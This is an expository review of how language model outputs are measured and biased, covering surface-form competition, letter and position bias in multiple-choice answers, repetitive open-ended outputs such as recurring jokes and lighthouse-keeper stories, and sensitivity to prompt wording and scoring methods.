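When the options are phrases, the score for each one measures the probability of only that wording, although other wordings can express the same outcome. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. As a result, "whirlpool bath" can score lower than a wrong option with a more common name.

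In their other example, the question was which country in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer.

Their correction resembles the one for "N/A". They divide the probability of an option $y$ after the full question $x$ by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:":

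$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Suppose "cup" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0005 after the generic phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.000002. After the question, "cup" is 5 times as likely as "whirlpool bath". But "cup" is only 4 times as likely after the question as after the generic phrase, while "whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely, so choosing the answer with the higher ratio selects "whirlpool bath".

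With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions.

The gains do not prove that synonyms were the problem, since the division also removes any general preference for common phrases. Holtzman and colleagues therefore reversed one task, scoring the premise given each option instead of each option given the premise. Every score was then the probability of the same string, so wordings could not compete, and all the scoring methods did well.

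The way a model splits words into tokens can favour some wordings too. Suppose "unhappy", "unwell" and "sad" are equally likely answers, and the model writes the first two as "un" plus a second token. The first token is "un" with probability 2/3 and "sad" with probability 1/3. At temperature 1, each answer still comes up a third of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "un" over "sad" from 2:1 to 4:1, so "sad" drops to 20% and the other two answers rise to 40% each.

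Models may also learn to give too much probability to text that is often part of something longer. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on numbers written in words and drawn from a known distribution. The models learned a uniform distribution fairly well overall, but gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which also begins "one hundred and six". It is not known whether large models trained on ordinary text have the same bias. Ranga and colleagues cite a finding that models favour "heads", which is a single token, over "tails", which takes several, but "heads" may also be more common in the training text.

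### Letter or position

Having a model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter avoids competition between different wordings of an answer, but models can favour some letters over others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on standard exams, including MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU, Meta's LLaMA-30B got 53.1% right with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

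A model that favours A could be favouring the letter or whichever option comes first. Moving the right answer to a different option cannot show which, because the first option is always labelled A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own test, in which some models avoided D.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of letters and positions by changing the labels. They either shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, or removed them and had the model choose the text of an option. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four figures as their measure of bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The bias was mainly a preference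 for letters, since shuffling them barely changed it and removing them almost eliminated it.

The evidence is less clear for other models. LLaMA-30B remained strongly biased without the letters, and the bias of the larger Llama 2 models rose slightly on two of the three exams. For open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the full text of each option, which reintroduces competition between wordings.

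Letters can even reduce a preference for position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions rather than answer them. When the options had letters, Llama models tended to make A the right answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B. Without letters, the right answer shifted towards the first position across models. The relative strength of letter and position preferences therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

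Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, removes both preferences without having to distinguish them. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's general preference for that letter multiplied by the probability the model would give the option shown there without that preference. Swapping the options changes the second factor for each letter but not the first.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, with the options swapped the second time. In the first order, the right answer is at A and the model gives A 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. After the swap, the wrong answer is at A and the model still gives A 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The preference for A is the geometric mean of the two odds, $\sqrt{4 \times 1.5} \approx 2.45$. Correcting for this preference gives the right answer odds of 4/2.45 = 1.63 in the first order. In the second order, the right answer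 is at B and its corrected odds are 2.45/1.5, which is also 1.63. The corrected model therefore gives the right answer a probability of 62% in both orders and chooses it both times, instead of choosing A both times.

When a question has four options, PriDe rotates them through all four positions and averages each letter's log probabilities. To save computation, it does this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the average letter preference to the rest.

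### What a letter count conceals

A preference estimated from a few questions cannot fit every question, and Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show what it leaves behind. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options and counted the share of answers that fell on each letter. If the model always chooses the same option, that option appears once at each letter and adds equally to all four counts. Only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the counts uneven. This leads to an exact formula:

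$$\text{unevenness of letters} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions, and the unevenness is the standard deviation of the letter shares among all questions.

Very different models can get the same score. Suppose moving the options changes one model's answer on 10% of questions, and it always chooses A on those. Moving them changes another model's answer on half the questions, and it chooses A on 40% of those and each other letter on 20%. Both models choose A 32.5% of the time overall and each other letter 22.5%, although the second changes its answer five times as often.

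Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average depending on which letter held the right answer. PriDe cut this variation to 9.6 points. It mainly reduced the models' skew towards particular letters, and left the flip rate (how often they changed their answers) almost unchanged.

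### Has position bias shrunk?

The bias is smaller in the best recent models, though the improvement is uneven. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on about 14,000 MMLU questions, moving every right answer to the same letter. The table compares these results with those of Zheng and colleagues. The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst letters when the prompt contains no solved examples.

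| Model | Study | Gap, direct answer | Gap, "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Zheng and colleagues | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Zheng and colleagues | 13.3 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | Zheng and colleagues | 7.1 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Li and colleagues | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Li and colleagues | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Li and colleagues | 1.6 | 3.4 |
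| DeepSeek-V4 | Li and colleagues | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Li and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap for OpenAI's models fell from 13.3 points with GPT-3.5-turbo to 3.6 with GPT-5.2. But DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap on direct answers than Llama-2-70B had in 2023. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model they tested did clearly worse than the largest ones, but size and bias were only weakly related among the models in between, and Qwen3-235B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

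Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most of the models. Zheng and colleagues had found that it lowered their measure for GPT-3.5-turbo only from 5.5 to 4.5. Li and colleagues call models with a built-in thinking mode "almost immune", but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek. One of them, DeepSeek-V4, had a gap of only 1.5 points even without the thinking mode.

Solved examples can bring the bias back. When the prompt included five of them and the models answered directly, the gap rose to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed, which would make this a form of the majority-label bias found in GPT-3.

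It can also return in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Each language was tested with 1,425 questions, so chance could explain a gap of one or two points but not gaps this large. DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 3.4 points or below in all five languages.

Part of the decline may reflect better knowledge of the answers. A model that flips on a question must get at least one of its rotations wrong, so with $K$ options and average accuracy $A$, the flip rate cannot exceed $K(1-A)$. A model that is right 98% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them. In Ok and colleagues' data, flip rates fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, and flips occurred mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. A small gap on an easy exam is therefore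 weak evidence about how a model behaves when it is unsure.

The same limit applies to the results in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on the American law school admission exam. When the researchers shuffled the options of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's accuracy moved from 98.8% to 98.7%, and only five questions changed between right and wrong, which is good evidence that order hardly matters to GPT-5 on this exam. Small models changed between right and wrong on 25–30% of questions, about equally in each direction. The paper attributes this to randomness rather than position, but a preference for one position could produce the same pattern. A model that answers A whenever it is unsure would gain some questions and lose about as many, because shuffling moves some right answers to A and others away from it.

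For the same reason, a biased model can get a fair overall score on an exam if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested how often three models could pick the right answer to a legal question from the options alone. Averaging over all four placements of the right answer changed the estimates by at most 0.022, so the original order did not distort the scores. The models could still have biases that cancel out in the average.

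### When token probabilities mislead

Reading the first token works only if the model would begin its reply with an answer. Suppose a chat model starts with "The" 95% of the time, "A" 3% and "B" 2%. Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 100% makes A the favourite at 60%. But if the replies that start with "The" usually continue "answer is B", users will usually see B. Qwen3-0.6B came close to this case in Ansari's test, because few of its replies were bare numbers.

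Early findings about letter preferences may therefore partly reflect how researchers read the answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the written answers of instruction-tuned models with their first-token probabilities, both raw and corrected with PriDe, when the options changed position. It concluded that these models are more robust than the first-token tests suggested. Li and colleagues scored the letter in the model's written answer, so this problem does not affect the gaps they found.

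GPT-3.5-turbo, like many closed models, returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues estimated its probabilities by sampling 100 answers per prompt. An option with a true probability of 1% will be missing from more than a third of such sets of 100 answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, treats reordering the options as the only workable correction for services that return only text.

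Once a model has written "so the answer is 7" in its reasoning, the next token will almost certainly be 7, even if the model could have reached other answers. Gu and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off before reading the digit probabilities, and relied on sampled answers for their main results. The probabilities they read show the model's immediate preference, which can differ from its preference after reasoning.

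## Collections of open-ended answers: metaphors, stories and jokes

Open-ended requests, such as those for a joke or a metaphor, have no target distribution to test a model against, but they are very common. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o sorted 37,426 short English questions that people had asked GPT-4 and classed 26,070 of them as having several good answers.

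Researchers study these requests by running the same one many times, grouping the answers by content and counting the groups. They have to decide when to treat two differently worded answers as the same, and what to compare the counts with. Both decisions can greatly change the result.

### Twenty-five jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, starting a new conversation each time. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and received 1,008 jokes because one wording sometimes produced several at once.

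The number of different jokes Jentzsch and Kersting found depended on how they compared the replies. Removing exact duplicates left 348, and ignoring layout and openings such as "How about this one" reduced that to 128. They then merged replies that made the same pun. For example, they counted a joke about why the bicycle fell over and one about why it didn't stand up by itself as the same, because in both the bicycle was "two-tired". Counted this way, 25 jokes made up just over 90% of all the original replies, and the four most common made up about half. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field.

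All 25 were old jokes that a web search could find. About half of the remaining 99 replies were altered versions of the same jokes, and some of the alterations spoiled them. In one, a man put his money in the blender to make time fly. This combined two jokes ChatGPT had learned, one about a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted cold hard cash, and another about a man who put his watch in the blender to make time fly.

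Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT was picking jokes from a fixed list. They took the uneven counts as evidence against this, because random picks would produce each joke about equally often. This evidence is weak, since models also choose very unevenly from lists printed in the prompt.

The study has no human comparison. One person asked for a joke a thousand times would probably repeat a few favourites too. For a service with many users, the more relevant comparison is a thousand people telling one joke each, and nobody knows how often they would tell the same one.

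### Merging and counting

Researchers need to merge equivalent answers before counting them, as the steps from 1,008 replies to 25 jokes show. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "What is the best music album ever?", and told it to reply with only a band and an album. In 50 runs at temperature 0.8, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 45 times and *Abbey Road* five times.

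Simply counting the albums gives two, which makes the answers look more varied than they are. The effective number of outcomes takes the shares into account. It is the exponential of the entropy $H$, taken with natural logarithms:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

If all the outcomes are equally common, the effective number is simply how many there are. For the 90/10 split, $H = -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$, and $e^{0.325} = 1.38$. The model's answers were therefore about as varied as if it had chosen evenly among 1.38 albums. (Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure entropy in bits and compute $2^H$, which gives the same number.)

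In another version, the prompt was "I love music" with a request for a 20-word answer that included a reason. At temperature 1.3, all 50 replies were worded differently, but they named only five albums. Merging replies that named the same album reduced the effective number from what would have been 50 to 2.0.

Merging answers requires judgement, which can determine the result. In a second task, Garcia-Lorite and Merino gave the model rules for classifying borrowers and described one who was clearly a medium risk. When the prompt asked for a classification followed by an explanation, some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves to "Medium risk". These replies are errors if the first line is counted as the answer, but every reply to that prompt is correct if the conclusion is counted instead. Garcia-Lorite and Merino merged the answers by hand and recommend testing the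 merging procedure along with the model.

The number of different answers also depends on how many times a researcher samples the model. After the remark "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon", the model named 7 albums in 50 runs at temperature 2.0 and 11 in 300 runs. The effective number rose only from 3.3 to 3.6, because the extra albums were rare.

The effective number can still hide a dominant answer. If 50 out of 100 replies give one answer and the other 50 are all different, the effective number is about 14, which sounds varied even though half of the users received the same answer. It is therefore best to report it with the share of the most common answer.

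Even a well-measured favourite is specific to the form of the request. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino let the model answer the album question freely, it produced ranked lists of four to seven albums. *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* did best overall, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Stories are harder to merge than jokes or albums because two stories can share a setting but differ in everything else. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) therefore counts recurring words instead of whole stories. The 20,000 stories came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story".

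A language model extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno then used a statistical method to find the smallest group of words that stood out as most common. At least one of the 11 words in this group appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. Three of the words were names, Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%), and the other professions included clockmaker, librarian and baker. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

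The 88.3% figure is hard to interpret alone, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these stories, and any large collection of stories has its own most common words. The comparison with human writing is more informative. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in 2,700 English-language novels from 2007 to 2021.

Frequencies per million words can exaggerate such a difference, since a story about Elias repeats his name many times. Hamilton and Mimno also counted words in 272,600 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, so the share of stories containing a word can be compared instead. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 235 of those stories, or 0.09%, and the share of the models' stories that contained it was about 600 times as large. Stories in both collections average roughly 650 words, so length doesn't explain the gap.

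The comparison is still not exact, because people on the forum write in response to a suggested premise, and a premise about dragons or time travel gives them little reason to include a lighthouse. A matched baseline would come from people told only to "write a story". They might well have favourite settings too, but it is hard to believe that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

Hamilton and Mimno report "little difference between models", which is true of the setting but not of the names. The table shows each word's frequency per million words.

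| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

About one in every 93 words Gemini wrote was "Elias", but the name hardly ever appeared in Claude's stories. GPT-5.4-Mini favoured Mara and OLMo favoured Elara. Pooling the models hides this pattern. If four models each used a single, different name, each model would have an effective number of 1, but the pooled stories would have an effective number of 4. Studies of open-ended answers therefore need to measure repetition within each model separately from similarity between models.

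The favourite names also depend on the request. The stories in *Experimental Narratives* (2023) were about people who create artificial humans or fall in love with them. For these, Llama 3 chose names much like those ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose, including Ada and Eve for the artificial humans and Alex and Liam for the lovers.

Hamilton and Mimno tested small models with very short prompts. They mention that larger models and more detailed prompts led to similar behaviour, but give no figures. They suspect post-training is the cause, because the 11 words are rare in both novels and web text.

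### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues studied a wider range of requests. They chose 100 of the open-ended questions they had found and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They reported that each model repeats itself and that different models converge on the same ideas. They called this pattern the "Artificial Hivemind".

Nobody could group so many answers by hand, so they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity:

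$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity between two answers is 1 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers for each model and question, and the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

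Some of the overlaps were word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers as points on a plane. The points formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

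### One river and no second cluster

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed both this example and the similarity scores. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues also gave them 2,150 answers from 43 open models in the original study. These do not include the exact set of answers in the published plot, so the re-examination tests the claim on closely related data.

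The two-dimensional plot of the 2,150 original answers captured only 18–19% of the variation in their embeddings, so points that look close together may be far apart in other dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ran three clustering methods on the fuller embeddings. These gave between four and 44 clusters for the original answers, though some coarse settings gave exactly two. The results vary too widely to establish how many ideas the answers contain.

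Reading the answers is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A separate run of a model then relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The first and second labels agreed on whether a river was present for all 100 answers from the new set and 98 of the 100 from the original set.

| | New answers | Original study's answers |
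|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Compare time to a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Compare time to a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| River's share of answers with one comparison | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The supposed second cluster, weavers, is small in both sets and is not the second most common comparison. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common in the new answers, and thieves were more common in the original ones.

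The effective numbers overstate the variety that most users would see. In the new set, 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, all from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86. One model's brainstorming lists also raised the effective number in the original set, and leaving that model out reduced it from 7.1 to 2.05.

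The re-examination therefore corrects the description of two clusters but strengthens the evidence that the answers are concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this, but argue that the many rare comparisons still matter because they show that models can produce alternatives without retraining. That seems right, but 26 of the 37 comparisons in the new set appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Models seem to produce most of the alternatives rarely when they give a single metaphor.

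Time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 12 topics and labelled the main idea of each answer in a sample from every topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, but 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote a passage from *Artificial Hivemind* that reports "just two primary clusters". The paper is now worded more cautiously, and the caption to the plot describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection".

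### How similar is 0.8?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison distribution. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs nearly always answer different questions. One answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's answers to the same question would easily score higher, even if the people disagreed completely. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

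Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They drew these pairs from the original study's answers, using Claude Fable 5 to label the idea in each answer for 15 prompts and pairing answers from different clusters of embeddings for 50 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
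|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and at a similar length. The 20% estimate is the more convincing of the two new ones, because the other depends on clusters formed from the embeddings themselves. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the usual clustering method failed and a fallback divided the answers into five groups. If a prompt's answers contained fewer than five ideas, some of the pairs counted as "different" would express the same idea.

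Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an excess remains even against this stricter comparison. Its size is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe their 61% as a share of pairs, but they say they used the same setup that produced the 79%, which is a share of averages. If the 61% is also a share of averages, it is not directly comparable with the figure for pairs with different ideas. The 61% also describes answers from the same model, whereas most of the pairs with different ideas probably came from different models.

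Cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. About 73% of the time, a random pair of answers with the same idea has a higher similarity than a random pair with different ideas, compared with 50% by chance.

To show in another way that models resemble each other, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each question and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the opposite extreme, in which the answers don't depend on the model at all. A random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model with probability 0.125, so it would include $25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$ models on average. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured how many of 25 people would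 appear in the top 50 if each had written 50 answers.

### The missing human answers

People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that does so 80% of the time could be less varied than people or just reproducing a human habit. The claim that models will narrow human expression requires evidence that their answers are less varied than the human answers they replace, and neither study provides that evidence for its prompts.

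Answers written by people have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results. Among these studies, only Hamilton and Mimno's work on stories avoided this problem. They used novels and forum posts that people had already written, although these were not answers to the same prompt.

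Researchers also disagree about whether changing the prompt helps. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method that excludes more or fewer unlikely tokens depending on the model's confidence. The answers stayed very similar, so they concluded that training would have to change as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the method's own human evaluations show no gain in diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods.

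Five new wordings of the metaphor prompt all spread the answers more widely in the embedding space. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. With the poet prompt, the effective number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 44 to 120.

The gain in ideas was much smaller. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of unclassified answers roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes both figures harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

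## Experiments that reword or reformat the prompt

To test whether incidental wording affects a model's answers, a researcher keeps the question the same, changes only its wording or format, runs each version many times and compares the outcome distributions. Asking for startling imagery instead of a metaphor would not test this, because it changes the request itself and so should change the answers.

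Some changes to a prompt's form, such as a stray space, don't alter what it asks, but a paraphrase might. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, rank such changes by their distance from the original meaning. Typos, spacing and punctuation are closest, followed by synonyms, changes of syntax, full paraphrases and, finally, added irrelevant context.

### Telling a wording effect from chance

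A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effect of wording from random variation between calls. Suppose a researcher asks a model a two-option question in five wordings, 200 times each, and the model chooses the first option in 42%, 48%, 55%, 61% and 70% of calls, depending on the wording. The average is 55.2%, and the standard deviation of the five shares is 10.9 percentage points.

If the wording made no difference, the five shares would be estimates of the same probability and would differ only by chance. Each would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the observed spread is 10.9 points, about three times as large. A chi-square test gives 38.7, and chance alone would produce a value above 9.5 only one time in twenty. Because independent variances add, subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the wording itself moves the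 share, $\sqrt{10.9^2 - 3.5^2}$, or about 10.3 points.

With only 20 calls per wording, the standard error would be 11 points and the same spread could easily be due to chance. For example, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested a small Llama model on factual questions after it had accepted a false correction from the user. It answered correctly in 24 of 47 cases with the original question and in 29 of 47 with a paraphrase. This 11-point gap was not statistically significant.

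*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in models' outputs to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. A researcher who compares one reply from each of two prompts can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

Extra calls reduce the sampling error but not the effect of having chosen a particular wording. If the $W$ wordings are a random sample of those that people might use, and each gets $n$ calls, the standard error of the average share is

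$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Wn}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation due to wording. In the example, 1,000 calls with a single wording would leave an error of about 10.5 points, nearly all of it from the wording. Spreading the same 1,000 calls over five wordings reduces it to 4.9.

Long replies need a different test because they can't be summarised as shares of answers. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) describes a test that takes several replies to each of two prompts and scores the similarity of replies to the same prompt and of replies to different prompts. It then compares the two sets of scores and shuffles them to see how large a difference chance would produce. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) presents the same approach and reports both the size of the shift and its p-value.

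### Searching for the best and worst format

Most early experiments measured accuracy rather than outcome distributions. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", the grammar can put the labels in capitals, replace the colons, change the spacing between the parts or mark the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. It never replaces the words, so the meaning is unlikely to change.

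Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of computation, so Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines. For each layout, the program keeps a probability distribution over its accuracy, based on the results so far. To find the best layout, it draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on a new batch of questions and updates that layout's distribution, so promising layouts get more tests. The program spends half its budget on this search and half on looking for the worst layout. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts it finds.

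One study varied the prompt layout on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks while keeping the solved examples in each prompt fixed. Across the tasks and the open models, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

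The gap between the best and worst of ten results is partly luck. If ten layouts were equally good, and the model answered a different set of 1,000 questions in each with accuracy near 50%, the gap would average about 5 points. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every layout, which reduces the gap expected from chance. Some of the median spread may still be noise, but chance cannot explain spreads of 70 points.

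Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with another layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significant lead with one layout therefore doesn't establish which model is better with other layouts.

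### A space, a greeting and a tip

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) counted how many answers changed when they altered the prompt. They tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and three Llama 2 models on 1,000 items from each of 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and judging grammar. An extra space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers.

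ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed, from 78.6% with the original prompt to 78.5% with a space at the start and 78.4% with a space at the end. The 0.2-point fall is a net loss of about 22 correct answers, so nearly all of the hundreds of changes must have offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another. "Hello", "Howdy!" and "Thank you" also changed many answers, and accuracy was 78.0% with each.

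Promises of money had little effect on ChatGPT's accuracy. It scored between 78.1% and 78.3% when the prompt offered a tip of $1 to $1,000, and 78.0% when the prompt said there would be no tip. The smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy varied much more. It scored 41.8% normally, 35.3% with the no-tip prompt and 52.6% with a promise of $10, but only 47.8% with a promise of $1,000.

Asking for an answer in a particular format had a larger effect. Every requested format changed at least 10% of ChatGPT's answers compared with a prompt that left the format open. When Salinas and Morstatter asked for JSON, a common data format, accuracy was 78.5%. It fell to 73.2% when they repeated the identical prompt with OpenAI's setting that forces a reply to be valid JSON.

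### The dispute over scoring

Rewording a prompt may affect the scoring more than it affects the model. If the scoring program accepts only "B", it marks a correct answer wrong when the model writes it as "(2)". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from such scoring errors, or from scoring the probabilities of fixed answers instead of reading what the model wrote.

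Researchers tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, they first scored the open models by the probability they gave each option. They then had the models write their answers, and a second model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

With probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The text also gives a range of 0.17 (17 points) under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge. The average correlation between rankings from different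 templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

A judge is not always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

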